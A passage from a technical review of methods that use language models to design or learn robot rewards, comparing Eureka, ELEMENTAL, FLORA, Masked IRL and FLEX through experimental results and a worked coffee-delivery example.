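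ELEMENTAL looks better on correlation with the built-in reward than on scores, but the correlation predicts the robot's behaviour poorly. On BallBalance, Eureka's reward had a correlation of -0.53, yet the robot scored within 3% of the best result. On Anymal, a four-legged robot, ELEMENTAL's reward had a correlation of 0.97, but the robot scored -0.83, well short of -0.03.

In the first round, about 80% of ELEMENTAL's programs ran without errors, against less than 50% of Eureka's. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4o is better suited to writing features than whole rewards. That seems right, since a feature function is a smaller task and ELEMENTAL's may take only the state as input. But a crash is a coding error, so it isn't evidence that GPT-4o chooses bad weights. Fitting the weights also took time. ELEMENTAL averaged 168 minutes per task, and Eureka averaged 68.

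### What the comparison leaves out

Eureka and ELEMENTAL differ in more than how they set the weights. ELEMENTAL gets demonstrations and images, while Eureka gets neither but does get a score for task success. Chen and colleagues didn't test ELEMENTAL's feature code with weights written by the language model, which would have isolated the value of fitting the weights.

Named features help on some tasks even without the revision step, when ELEMENTAL fits weights to its first set of features and stops. This version scores 5.05 on Ant and 3.65 on Humanoid, compared with 0.88 and 2.13 for IRL alone. It does slightly worse than IRL alone on BallBalance, and neither method makes meaningful progress on the two hand tasks or the cabinet task.

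Revision makes the hard tasks work, raising the score on AllegroHand from 0.02 to 22.97 and on FrankaCabinet from 0.00 to 0.36. Part of this gain may come from having more tries, because ELEMENTAL generates three feature functions per round and removing the later rounds removes two thirds of the total. Generating the same number of functions without feedback would have shown how much the feedback adds.

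The demonstrations came from trained policies, not people, so they lack the errors people make when they get tired or overlook part of the task. Training such a policy also requires a reward that already works. A person can instead guide the coffee robot's arm by hand, but guiding every joint of a running humanoid would be much harder. Chen and colleagues list inconsistent and imperfect human demonstrations, along with training time, as problems for future work.

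### Running backward and other changes

GPT-4o's training data may have included IsaacGym's reward functions, which were public before the model's cutoff date. To check whether the methods depended on this, Chen and colleagues changed the Ant task, in which a four-legged robot runs forward. They reversed the order of the numbers in the state, reduced gravity from 9.81 to 5.00, or changed the goal to running backward. The methods started from scratch on each variant, so this tests whether they can learn in an unfamiliar setting, not whether a reward learned on the original task still works there.

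| Ant variant | Eureka, best run | ELEMENTAL, best run | Eureka, mean | ELEMENTAL, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.88 | 8.49 | 4.44 | 6.80 |
| Reversed state | 5.96 | 8.47 | 4.11 | 7.40 |
| Lighter gravity | 4.39 | 5.89 | 2.94 | 4.35 |
| Running backward | 5.62 | 9.30 | 3.51 | 7.41 |

The reported gain of 41.3% is the average over all four rows, using the best of three runs. This average includes the original task, which doesn't really test generalisation. Without that task, the gain rises to 47%.

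Chen and colleagues report the best of three runs for all nine main tasks, which usually makes a new method look better than it is. On Ant, though, it helped Eureka, whose runs varied more. By mean score, ELEMENTAL's average lead is 73%. Three runs are very few, and Eureka's standard deviations are between 2 and 3, but this is still the paper's best evidence that ELEMENTAL is more reliable.

The evidence that GPT-4o had memorised the rewards is weaker. Reversing the state lowered Eureka's mean from 4.44 to 4.11, a trivial change given that spread. Lighter gravity lowered both methods' means by about a third. But when the task was changed to running backward, Eureka's mean fell by about a fifth and ELEMENTAL's rose a little.

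### Do the pictures matter?

To test the effect of the images, Chen and colleagues removed them, replaced them with the demonstration written out as text, or replaced them with random visual demonstrations. They had no access to ALGAE's code, so they used the text version to stand in for its way of presenting demonstrations. This version leaves out ALGAE's wrong trajectory and doesn't add features one at a time, so it doesn't test ALGAE as a whole.

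| Task | Real images | No images | Text | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 233.92 | 178.68 | 207.51 | 269.46 |
| BallBalance | 464.40 | 304.58 | 412.17 | 352.53 |
| Quadcopter | -0.30 | -1.01 | -0.92 | -1.07 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Ant | 8.49 | 8.16 | 7.43 | 7.13 |
| Humanoid | 4.70 | 4.49 | 4.60 | 3.93 |
| Anymal | -0.83 | -1.41 | -0.88 | -1.07 |
| AllegroHand | 22.97 | 18.52 | 7.07 | 20.75 |
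| ShadowHand | 2.71 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2.33 |

Real images worked better than either no images or text on all nine tasks, so the result is probably not luck alone. But if Chen and colleagues tuned their settings on the full system, that gave it an advantage over every stripped-down version.

On Cartpole, random images (last column) gave the best result, even better than the built-in reward. They also beat no images on six of the nine tasks, though by only 0.02 on FrankaCabinet. A random demonstration can't teach the model how to balance a pole. The most likely explanation is that scores vary a lot from run to run, so the best of three can change by tens of points on Cartpole by chance. On ShadowHand, random images scored 2.33, so the gap between 2.71 with demonstration images and 0.03 with no images is weak evidence that the demonstrations are essential.

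The averages for the Ant variants support the same conclusion. On the original task, ELEMENTAL averaged 7.03 without images and 6.80 with them, but images seemed to help when the robot had to run backward (7.41 with images, 6.02 without) and in lighter gravity (4.35 with, 2.57 without).

Real images probably help, but these experiments can't show how much. The strongest evidence comes from the cabinet task, where the robot has to reach for the handle, grip it and pull, in that order. Only real images raised the result above 0.02, and experts had picked those frames by hand.

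How much the images help also matters for the comparison with Eureka. Without them, ELEMENTAL beats Eureka on Ant, Humanoid, Anymal and AllegroHand, loses on the other four tasks where Eureka's code ran, and makes almost no progress on ShadowHand. Much of ELEMENTAL's 42.3% advantage could be noise if the images help less than they appear to. If they do help a lot, they account for at least as much of the advantage as fitting the weights with IRL.

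### Later work on similar robots

Methods that write the whole reward have since scored higher on the same robots. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o, Eureka beat ELEMENTAL's published results on five of the seven shared tasks, while ELEMENTAL was ahead on Ant and, narrowly, AllegroHand. In Liu and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, Eureka was ahead on all seven, scoring 12.35 on Ant and 7.95 on Humanoid.

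These comparisons with ELEMENTAL are not fair. Neither team ran ELEMENTAL, and both let Eureka try 80 reward programs, while ELEMENTAL tries at most nine feature functions. Liu and colleagues also trained the final policies for 20,000 rounds. ELEMENTAL's 2024 scores probably understate what the method could do today, because a newer vision-language model would surely write better features. The newer results do show that a language model can write a good complete reward for robots this complicated, given a success score and enough attempts.

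Other ways of dividing up reward design have made more progress on physical robots. *PDM* (2026) trains real legged robots to climb onto boxes and do forward flips. Its reward combines a measure of how closely the robot's motion matches demonstrated motion with a few hand-written terms for the goal. For the flip and the climb, those terms reward reaching the goal but don't specify how to move, so the robot learns that from the demonstrations. *PDM* uses no language model, and engineers choose the reward weights.

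Of the methods tested on a real robot arm, FLORA is the most similar to ELEMENTAL. *Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a seven-jointed Franka. A language model writes a program that estimates progress on the task from the three-dimensional movement of points tracked in camera images, rather than from a simulator's exact state. Bayesian optimisation then fits the program's thresholds and weights to five demonstrations. The fit is good when estimated progress keeps rising through each demonstration and the program identifies the same stages as GPT-4.1 did.

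The robot then practises with this reward. After 20 minutes, it succeeded in all 20 attempts at both opening a box and inserting a peg, compared with 8 and 5 successes using the best competing reward model, which caught up within 40 minutes. After an hour, it could unscrew a light bulb in 9 of 20 attempts, which it never did using the competing model.

Splitting structure from numbers also helped in simulation. Xu and colleagues replaced the written program with a neural network trained on the same five successful demonstrations. The network tracked progress slightly better on successful runs but was worse at ranking successes above partial failures. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.60 with the true order, compared with 0.80 for the program. The demonstrations contain no failures to learn from, so knowledge about failures has to come from the program's structure.

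However, FLORA solves a different problem from the coffee robot's. Its reward only adds guidance to a success signal, in a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. This prevents the robot from collecting reward without finishing the job. It also means the demonstrations can't change which way of finishing is best. If success means delivering the coffee, and sooner is better, the best policy is still path A, even if all five demonstrations went around the laptop.

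## How can language tell the robot what to ignore?

ALGAE and ELEMENTAL use language to find features that the robot lacks, but a robot can also have too much information. The coffee robot's state includes the positions of the laptop, the person and the table, and a neural network that learns its reward from the whole state can fit a few demonstrations using almost any of them. Someone who says "Stay away from the laptop" is requesting a behaviour and also implying that most of the rest of the state doesn't matter. The first neural-network systems to combine commands with IRL used the request but not the implication.

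### One reward for many commands

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, trained one network to produce rewards for many household commands, such as "move the cup to the bed". The network takes a command and a set of small images that label each object by type, and outputs a reward. They trained it using maximum-entropy IRL, with ten demonstrations per task. They divided each simulated house into a grid so they could calculate the expected visits to every position exactly instead of estimating them by sampling.

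They learned a reward instead of a policy because a command means the same thing in every house, but the route differs. A reward for "go to the fruit bowl" can be little more than a fruit-bowl detector. In houses the network had not seen, a robot using the learned reward completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 8.5% for a policy trained to copy the best actions. A network trained directly on the true rewards reached 65.7%.

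Those figures are for a robot that can plan perfectly in the new house. When the robot had to learn the route by trial and error, its success rate with the IRL reward fell to 8.0%. Exploration was much of the problem, since even the network trained on true rewards led to only 9.2% success. When Fu and colleagues added hints that guided the robot towards the goal, success rose to 57.5% with that network but only to 14.9% with the IRL network. They suspect that small, meaningless variations in the IRL reward misled the robot.

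*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2020) used an adversarial form of IRL and generated extra goals during training to help the network generalise. In both systems, though, the command is only another input to the network. If the person always sits behind the laptop, the network can respond to "Stay away from the laptop" by avoiding the person, and nothing in the training discourages this.

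### Hiding parts of the scene

A more direct way to make a robot ignore something is to hide it. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, did this for robots that learn a policy directly from demonstrations, without first inferring a reward. Software turns the robot's view into a list of objects and colours, and GPT-4 uses the instruction to classify each item as relevant or irrelevant. An image editor then sets the pixels of relevant objects to one and all the others to zero, and the policy learns from these simplified images. If the instruction is to bring fruit, the images show an orange but not a brush.

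They tested this in a simulated tabletop world with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. The policies succeeded more often than ordinary imitation with every dataset size from 10 to 50 demonstrations, and performed better when a distractor appeared or the relevant objects changed colour. Eighteen people who picked the relevant items by hand got similar results but took much longer. On a Spot robot, one demonstration per task was enough for the robot to fetch fruit and throw away drinks consistently. Most failures there came from software that detected an object but described it badly.

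GPT-4 keeps only what the instruction implies, so it can miss preferences the person leaves unstated. Someone who asks a robot to throw away a can may also want it to steer around a laptop on the floor, but the request gives GPT-4 no reason to keep the laptop visible. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) looks for these unspoken preferences in the demonstrations. If a person behaves differently in two scenes that look identical after masking, something the mask hid must have influenced them. GPT-4 receives descriptions of both scenes, proposes preferences that could explain the change, and gives each one a probability. If the probabilities are too evenly spread, the robot asks the person.

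On nine simulated tasks, this tended to beat masking from the instruction alone, but the advantage was statistically significant on only four. For 12 people with personal preferences, such as a favourite food, asking them worked better than letting GPT-4 guess. After a demonstration of avoiding a drill, Spot also avoided a laptop, which is the kind of generalisation the coffee robot needs.

More recent methods for policies differ in how they decide what to hide. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) have people attach physical markers to relevant objects and describe what they are focusing on as they demonstrate. Without these cues, a robot might learn to reach for the spot beside a bowl because the bowl stood next to the cup in every demonstration. *TransMASK* (2026) has the robot learn which parts of its state to mask. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action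 Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) needs no training and uses the instruction to paint distractors out of the camera image before passing the image to an existing policy.

### From an instruction to a relevance mask

Hwang and colleagues released Masked IRL in November 2025 and published it at the 2026 International Conference on Robotics and Automation. It learns a reward using masks over a state of 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. GPT-4o receives the instruction and an explanation of each number, reasons through the numbers one at a time, and outputs a relevance mask, which has a one or a zero for each. For "Stay away from the laptop", an accurate mask has ones for the positions of the gripper and the laptop, and zeros for the other 13 numbers.

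The prompt includes some geometry, such as advice to measure horizontal distance to bulky objects like the person. It also describes how the gripper's axes line up with the cup, so that GPT-4o can find the entries of the rotation matrix that matter for "Carry the cup upright".

In Masked IRL, the mask selects raw coordinates, and a neural network has to learn from the demonstrations that the distance between the gripper and the laptop matters. Nobody has to write code for that feature, but Masked IRL has no named features or list of weights for a person to read, as ALGAE and ELEMENTAL do.

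The network also needs the instruction itself, because "Stay close to the laptop" has the same mask as "Stay away from the laptop". A pretrained text model converts the instruction into numbers, which the network uses to scale and shift each entry of the state. Scaling an entry by zero would remove its effect, so the network could learn to ignore the person's position even without a mask. However, ordinary IRL does not penalize the network for using that position when doing so fits the demonstrations equally well.

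### The masking loss

Hwang and colleagues supply the reason by adding a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\sum_{s\in\tau}\;\sum_{j:\,m_j=0}\Delta_j(s),\qquad \Delta_j(s)=\big|r_\theta(s,\ell)-r_\theta(s+\varepsilon e_j,\,\ell)\big|.$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $m_j$ is the mask's entry for the $j$-th number in the state, and $r_\theta$ is the network's reward. The expression $s+\varepsilon e_j$ stands for a copy of $s$ with random noise $\varepsilon$, between 0 and 1, added to the $j$-th number only, so $\Delta_j(s)$ is the resulting change in the reward. The inner sum covers only the numbers with a zero in the mask, so the penalty grows only when the reward changes in response to something irrelevant. Training minimises

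$$\mathcal L_{\text{IRL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{IRL}}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Consider the coffee example with the person sitting behind the laptop, using named features for simplicity. Weights of (-5.2, 0), (0, -5.2) and (-2.6, -2.6) on the laptop and the person fit the demonstrations equally well. If the mask marks the person as irrelevant, training adds noise to the feature for closeness to the person, which changes the reward by the noise times that feature's weight. The noise averages 0.5, so the penalties are 0, 2.6 and 1.3, and training selects (-5.2, 0). At the rearranged desk, a robot with these weights takes A and stays clear of the keyboard.

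In effect, the noise creates scenes in which the person has moved and everything else has stayed put. These are the scenes that the demonstrations lacked, and the mask specifies that the reward should be the same in them. (The noise changes one number at a time, so the penalty could miss a reward that responds only when two irrelevant numbers change together.)

The approach builds on *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), which points out that the same feature can be misleading in one situation and vital in another. A self-driving car should usually ignore a neighbouring car's speed, but at a crosswalk, that car's braking may be the only sign of a hidden pedestrian. Ghosal and colleagues first train a model to predict which features matter in each context, using human annotations on a small part of the data, then train a second model to be insensitive to the other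 features. In Masked IRL, the instruction supplies the context and GPT-4o replaces the human annotators.

### Why not just delete the irrelevant numbers?

Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero, as the pixel masks do, is simpler. But GPT-4o makes mistakes, and the network couldn't learn from a relevant number that was wrongly set to zero.

Suppose the person sits elsewhere, so that only length and closeness to the laptop matter, and GPT-4o wrongly marks the laptop as irrelevant. If that feature is deleted, IRL can use only length. It fits the weight of about -0.28 from the earlier example, and the robot takes A, which passes over the keyboard. The masking loss only penalizes reliance on the laptop feature. With $\lambda=0.1$ and the average log-likelihood, the weights settle at about (-3.7, -3.5) and B gets a probability of 0.68. The robot still takes B because the demonstrations outweigh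 the wrong mask.

This tolerance depends on $\lambda$. Above about 0.37 in this example, the weight on the laptop falls to zero and the penalty is as harmful as deletion. Hwang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 in simulation and 1 on the real robot, but those values aren't comparable with the example's because their network and state are on a different scale. The demonstrations also have to contain evidence against a wrong mask. At the desk where the person sits behind the laptop, the demonstrations wouldn't correct a mask that kept the person and dropped the laptop, because they fit both explanations.

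Masked IRL is also protected against wrong masks because it uses one network for every preference. If the mask for one instruction is wrong, correct masks for other instructions that mention the laptop can counteract its effect on the network.

### What does "Stay away" refer to?

People often leave the object out of an instruction. If the person only says "Stay away", the mask could cover the laptop, the person or the table. Before making the mask, Masked IRL gives GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration and a reference trajectory, which is the shortest path between the same two points. GPT-5 then completes the instruction so that it explains the difference between the two paths. ALGAE also compares paths, but its reference is the robot's best attempt under its current reward. The shortest path is available before the robot has learned anything, though it doesn't become more informative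 as the robot improves.

In the coffee example, the shortest path is A. If the person demonstrates B, the obvious difference from A is the distance from the laptop, so the instruction becomes "Stay away from the laptop". The one demonstration in ten that follows A has no difference to explain.

If the demonstration avoids two objects, GPT-5 may return two instructions. Hwang and colleagues pair the demonstration with each one, which they describe as extra training data. But if the person is sitting behind the laptop and wants the robot to avoid only one of them, half of those pairs would be wrong.

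The prompt again helps a good deal, by naming the three possible objects and including a worked example in which the arm passes high over both the table and the laptop. The example's answer is "Stay away from the table", on the grounds that a laptop is flat and people who want to avoid it would move sideways. This convention is sensible, but it would produce the wrong mask for someone who lifts the cup high over a keyboard to protect it.

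### Results with clear instructions

The task is to hand over a coffee mug with a Franka arm. In simulation, the true preferences involve five features: distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. Each feature has a weight of 1, -1 or 0, which gives $3^5-1=242$ possible preferences, excluding the all-zero case.

Hwang and colleagues trained the networks on 40 of these preferences and then fine-tuned them on 30 others, with up to 10 demonstrations for each. They measured win rate, the share of trajectory pairs that the learned reward ranks in the same order as the true one. Guessing would score 50%. The main baseline was the same network without the masking loss, so the comparison isolates the effect of that loss. This baseline amounts to Fu and colleagues' approach with a newer design.

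Masked IRL matched or beat this baseline throughout, with win rates up to 15% higher. The baseline needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. Deleting state also worked well when the masks were correct, but it did badly with GPT-4o's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. The masking loss kept its advantage over the baseline with those masks, which supports the argument for using a penalty instead of deletion.

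In an earlier version of the work, *Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Language Conditioned Reward Learning*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and Bobu trained a separate network for each preference, with no instruction as input. The masking loss helped most when only one feature mattered, and its advantage shrank as the number of relevant features rose to five. This would be expected if the loss works by removing irrelevant information, because five relevant features leave little to remove. They also tested a shared network on 49 instructions that were not used in training, and the masking loss helped without fine-tuning.

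However, the demonstrations need to provide unusually little information about these preferences. Since every relevant feature counts equally, a clear instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop and close to the table" specifies the whole reward, including the direction of each preference. The network uses the demonstrations to learn what such phrases mean in terms of coordinates. It never has to learn that one person would accept twice as long a detour as another to protect the laptop, which is the main thing demonstrations contribute in the coffee example. The results are good evidence that masks reduce the data needed to connect words with states, but they don't show whether Masked IRL can learn personal trade-offs.

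### Results with vague instructions

Hwang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on vague versions of six simple instructions, which told the robot to stay close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Some versions left out the object ("Stay close") and others left out the relation ("Table"). GPT-5's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time, averaged over five rounds. Guessing at random among the three objects, or between "close" and "away", would be right about 42% of the time. GPT-5 was therefore using the demonstrations, but its suggestions still missed the right instruction nearly a quarter of the time.

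Precision and recall measure the quality of the resulting masks. Precision is the share of the numbers a mask marks as relevant that actually are, recall is the share of relevant numbers that it marks, and F1 combines the two.

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.531 | 0.910 | 0.670 |
| Clarified | 0.705 | 0.882 | 0.783 |
| Clear | 0.789 | 1.000 | 0.882 |

Hwang and colleagues write that clarification improves every measure, but recall falls slightly, from 0.910 to 0.882. The drop is only a little larger than the standard error of 0.024, so it may be chance. A real drop is also plausible, because GPT-4o can mark several objects as relevant when given only "Stay away", and so rarely miss the right one. Given a clarified instruction, it usually marks only one object, which may be the wrong one.

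Leaving a relevant number out of the mask does more harm than including an irrelevant one. If the mask includes the person unnecessarily, the demonstrations can still show that the person doesn't matter, but if it omits the laptop, the masking loss trains the reward to ignore the laptop. Clarification therefore removes many harmless errors and possibly adds a few serious ones.

On new preferences, clarified instructions improved every method's win rate, and Masked IRL with clarified instructions scored 21.4% higher than the unmasked baseline with ambiguous instructions. That figure combines the effects of clarification and masking, and it is somewhat optimistic because Hwang and colleagues trained on the most accurate of the five rounds of clarification. A robot in a home couldn't choose the most accurate round, because it would need to know already what the person meant.

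A newer language model would probably misinterpret fewer demonstrations. But when two interpretations fit a demonstration equally well, a newer model wouldn't help, and the robot would do better to ask the user, as the preference-conditioned method does.

### Results on a real arm

For the real robot, two experts guided a Franka arm through 1,200 demonstrations. These covered 50 preferences, with two demonstrations in each of 12 arrangements of the objects. (MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* gives the number of demonstrations as 50, apparently confusing it with the number of preferences.)

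Masked IRL had higher win rates than the baselines on preferences it hadn't trained on, and its rewards changed less when Hwang and colleagues added noise to irrelevant numbers. The second result is almost guaranteed, because the masking loss trains for it directly. Regret is more informative. It measures how much true reward the robot loses by choosing the trajectory its learned reward ranks highest instead of the best one. Regret was 44.8% lower than the unmasked baseline's with GPT-4o's masks and 59.4% lower with correct masks.

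So the benefit holds for real, imperfect movements, and better masks would increase it. But the robot chose among recorded test trajectories instead of planning its own, which limits how badly it could behave under a flawed reward. The demonstrators were also experts acting out assigned preferences. People demonstrating their own preferences and describing them in their own words would probably be less consistent.

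### What people leave unsaid

A mask made from an instruction treats anything the instruction doesn't cover as irrelevant. Someone who says "Stay away from the laptop" almost certainly also wants the cup to stay upright, but considers it too obvious to mention. The mask that Masked IRL counts as accurate for this instruction has zeros for the gripper's rotation, so the masking loss trains the reward to ignore rotation, even when it spills the coffee. If the person kept the cup level in every demonstration, the demonstrations would push the reward toward favoring a level cup, and the outcome would depend on $\lambda$.

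Hwang and colleagues' experiments don't test this conflict because the researchers built the instructions from the true preferences. Whatever an instruction left out was irrelevant, apart from the words they removed on purpose. According to MIT AeroAstro, Hwang says the method can help with things a person might not describe, such as a laptop that the robot could bump into while fetching a snack. But the published clarification prompt requires GPT-5 to keep the person's exact wording and fill in what is missing. GPT-5 can turn "Stay away" into "Stay away from the laptop", but it can't add "and keep the cup upright".

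Masked IRL is also limited by its state, which contains exact coordinates for a fixed set of objects. A mask can only remove things from that set, so if the desk also holds a phone that the robot doesn't track, no mask can make the reward depend on it. MIT AeroAstro reports that the team plans to add cameras. FLEX, from *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, masks named features instead of raw coordinates and can also add missing ones.

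## How can a person correct the robot's features in words?

In Masked IRL, the person gives the instruction before learning starts, so they have to think of everything that matters in advance. It's often easier to object once something has gone wrong.

Suppose a wooden bowl is on the desk where the apple was, and the robot's only features are length and closeness to the bowl. As with the apple, weights of about +1.9 and -6.5 reproduce the ten demonstrations exactly, and the robot takes B. Then somebody moves the bowl next to the detour, so its closeness becomes 0 on A, 0.6 on B and 0.4 on C. With the same weights, A now scores highest, and the robot carries the coffee over the keyboard. The person says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!"

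Researchers at MIT and New York University built FLEX, which turns a person's complaints into edits to the robot's list of features, while demonstrations still set the weights on those features.

### Three ways for a feature list to be wrong

This robot's list lacks the laptop and includes a bowl that nobody cares about. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, argue that a robot's representation should capture everything relevant to the person and nothing else. In simplified notation, they score it by

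$$-\min_F\sum_s\big\|F^\top\phi_R(s)-\phi_H(s)\big\|^2-\lambda\dim(\phi_R),$$

where $\phi_R$ and $\phi_H$ are the robot's and the person's features and $F$ is the best linear translation from one to the other. A missing feature makes the translation worse, and every extra feature costs $\lambda$.

The FLEX paper adds a third fault, a feature at the wrong level of generality. For example, the robot may track distance to the laptop when the person worries about all electronics. In the formula this is a missing feature, but it only shows in scenes that contain a phone or some other device, because the robot's feature matches the person's when the laptop is the only device there.

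In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish missing features from existing features that fail in new scenes. If a vase stood on the laptop during training and the laptop has since moved, the robot can't determine whether its learned feature should track the laptop or the vase. They warn that a robot that treats every such failure as a missing feature will keep adding features, and that the extra features lead to spurious correlations. ALGAE can only add features, so it is open to that objection.

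### One sentence, three edits

FLEX applies the operations ADD, GENERALIZE and MASK, always in that order. At each step, GPT-4o receives a description of the scene, the original instruction, the earlier corrections, the newest correction and the current feature list.

For **ADD**, GPT-4o judges whether the existing features already cover the correction. If they don't, it names one new feature, and a second query produces the code. For example, if the existing features are length and closeness to the bowl, neither covers a correction about the laptop, so GPT-4o adds a feature for closeness to the laptop. The prompt allows only one new feature per correction, about one type of object, so someone who complains about the laptop and the tilted cup together may have to repeat one of the complaints.

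In **GENERALIZE**, GPT-4o first states the purpose behind the correction in at most two sentences, such as protecting devices from liquid. It then picks the features on the list that serve that purpose and gives them a broader name. New code replaces the old, and closeness to the laptop becomes closeness to electronics. The idea comes from GIFT.

GPT-4o has to choose the broader name from a list of properties attached to each object. The laptop's list is "laptop", "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone's is "phone", "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". The two devices share "metal" and "electronic", so GPT-4o needs some common sense to pick the right one, but a researcher had already included the answer in the lists.

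In the **MASK** step, GPT-4o returns 1 for each feature the robot needs to compute the reward and 0 for the rest. This extends the approach of Peng and colleagues, who had a language model hide irrelevant objects from a robot's view. Earlier corrections matter a lot in this step. In one published example, a person first complains about the coffee swinging and later says, "Ignore what I said about the bowl, just avoid the laptop." GPT-4o removes the bowl feature. Taken literally, "just" would also remove the feature for the cup's orientation, but the earlier complaint gives GPT-4o a reason to keep it.

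The order matters because a new feature has to pass through the other two steps. If GENERALIZE ran before ADD, the laptop feature would be added too late to be broadened, and the phone would stay unprotected until the next correction. If MASK ran before GENERALIZE, it might respond to a complaint about a phone by discarding the laptop feature before GENERALIZE could broaden it.

MASK removes a feature entirely, so demonstrations can't outweigh a wrong mask the way they can in Masked IRL. Fixing the mistake depends on the person, who can object again and prompt ADD to restore the feature.

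### Refitting the weights

After the edits, the robot uses the new feature list to run maximum-entropy IRL on the demonstrations. FLEX assumes that a correction gives information only about features, so a phrase such as "even further away" does not directly affect the weights.

With length and closeness to electronics as the features, both weights settle at about -5.2, and the robot takes B at the rearranged desk. Without MASK, the bowl would stay on the list, and many combinations of the three weights would fit the demonstrations equally well. Gradient ascent from zero would end at about -1.4 on length, -2.4 on electronics and -3.5 on the bowl, which matches the ten demonstrations exactly. But at the rearranged desk, these weights give A a reward of -3.8, B -4.5 and C -4.2, so the robot would take A and carry the coffee over the keyboard again, even though it now has the feature the person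 complained about.

GENERALIZE helps when a phone replaces the laptop. A robot that tracks only laptops now computes a closeness of zero everywhere, so it prefers the shortest path, A. A robot that tracks electronics computes the same three values as before, 1.0, 0.2 and 0, so it takes B without a new demonstration.

FLEX's prompts call for such features to be averaged over all matching objects. In the example code for the arm, an object more than 0.4 metres from the gripper contributes zero, so distant objects lower the average. Suppose the laptop is back and a phone lies at the far end of the desk, out of range of every path. Average closeness to electronics halves to 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and A and B tie at -7.8. Adding a calculator beside the phone makes the robot choose A, which carries the coffee over the laptop. Summing the values instead of averaging them would fix this. The published coffee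 sequence couldn't have revealed the problem, because its laptop and phone either overlap or appear separately.

### Seven scenarios on a grid

The first experiments used two versions of a nine-by-nine grid. One was a kitchen, where the robot had to avoid a stove and a kettle, and a fridge served as a distraction. In the other, the robot had to avoid lava and a swamp, while a meadow was harmless. Each of seven scenarios paired a correction, such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove", with a starting list of features, and each list needed a different combination of edits. Simulated experts supplied the demonstrations.

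The FLEX team compared FLEX with ALGAE and two other methods. Mask-From-Exhaustive (MFE) has GPT-4o list every feature it can and then remove the irrelevant ones. Unscaffolded (USF) requests the whole new feature list in one prompt. The scores are normalised rewards, averaged over five random layouts.

| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE | MFE | USF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
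| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Generalise and mask | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

FLEX has or ties for the best score in every row. ALGAE's score for adding and masking together is oddly low. It scored 1.00 when it only had to add the stove and 0.95 when the only fault was an unnecessary fridge, but 0.59 when it had to add the stove with the fridge already on the list. The bowl example suggests a possible reason. If closeness to the fridge happens to explain the demonstrated detours, the robot's best attempt already looks right, so ALGAE has no difference between the attempt and the demonstrations from which to identify the missing stove.

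The FLEX team concludes that all three operations are necessary. That is probably true for these scenarios, which the team designed to need all three, but the comparison is indirect because the other methods differ from FLEX in other ways too. The paper says its ALGAE baseline used the person's correction, but it also says the baseline followed the original prompts exactly, and Peng and colleagues wrote those prompts for a pair of trajectories and a task description. It is therefore unclear how much the baseline used the person's words. Running FLEX with one operation switched off would have been a more direct test.

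USF, the single-prompt method, was erratic, but its average of 0.80 was higher than ALGAE's 0.75 and MFE's 0.76. All the FLEX experiments used GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). USF would probably gain the most from a newer model, because it leaves the organisation of its edits entirely to the model.

The team also ran each operation alone 105 times. ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these mistakes are independent, about one correction in six contains at least one. They barely affect the rewards, so many of them must be harmless. Some may not be mistakes in the ordinary sense, because two of the kitchen scenarios have the same starting features and the same sentence about the stove, but GENERALIZE is expected to broaden "stove" to "heat source" in only one of them.

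### Corrections that pile up

A robot in a home would receive corrections for months, in scenes that keep changing. To imitate this, the FLEX team wrote sequences of five corrections for a simulated Franka arm, each starting from the feature list that the previous one left behind. The arm carried coffee near electronics, a lit candle near paper goods, or a bowling ball near fragile tableware. The coffee sequence goes like this:

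1. There is only a bowl on the table, and the person, wrongly thinking it matters, tells the robot to go near it.
2. A laptop appears, and the person asks the robot not to spill on it.
3. The bowl overlaps the laptop, so one feature pulls the arm in while the other pushes it away. The person tells the robot to ignore the bowl.
4. A phone overlaps the laptop. A robot that tracks only laptops avoids both, and the person is satisfied.
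5. The laptop is gone and the phone remains. The person asks the robot not to spill on the phone either.

The fourth stage creates the same ambiguity as when the person sits directly behind the laptop. The person could say in one sentence which device matters, but has no reason to.

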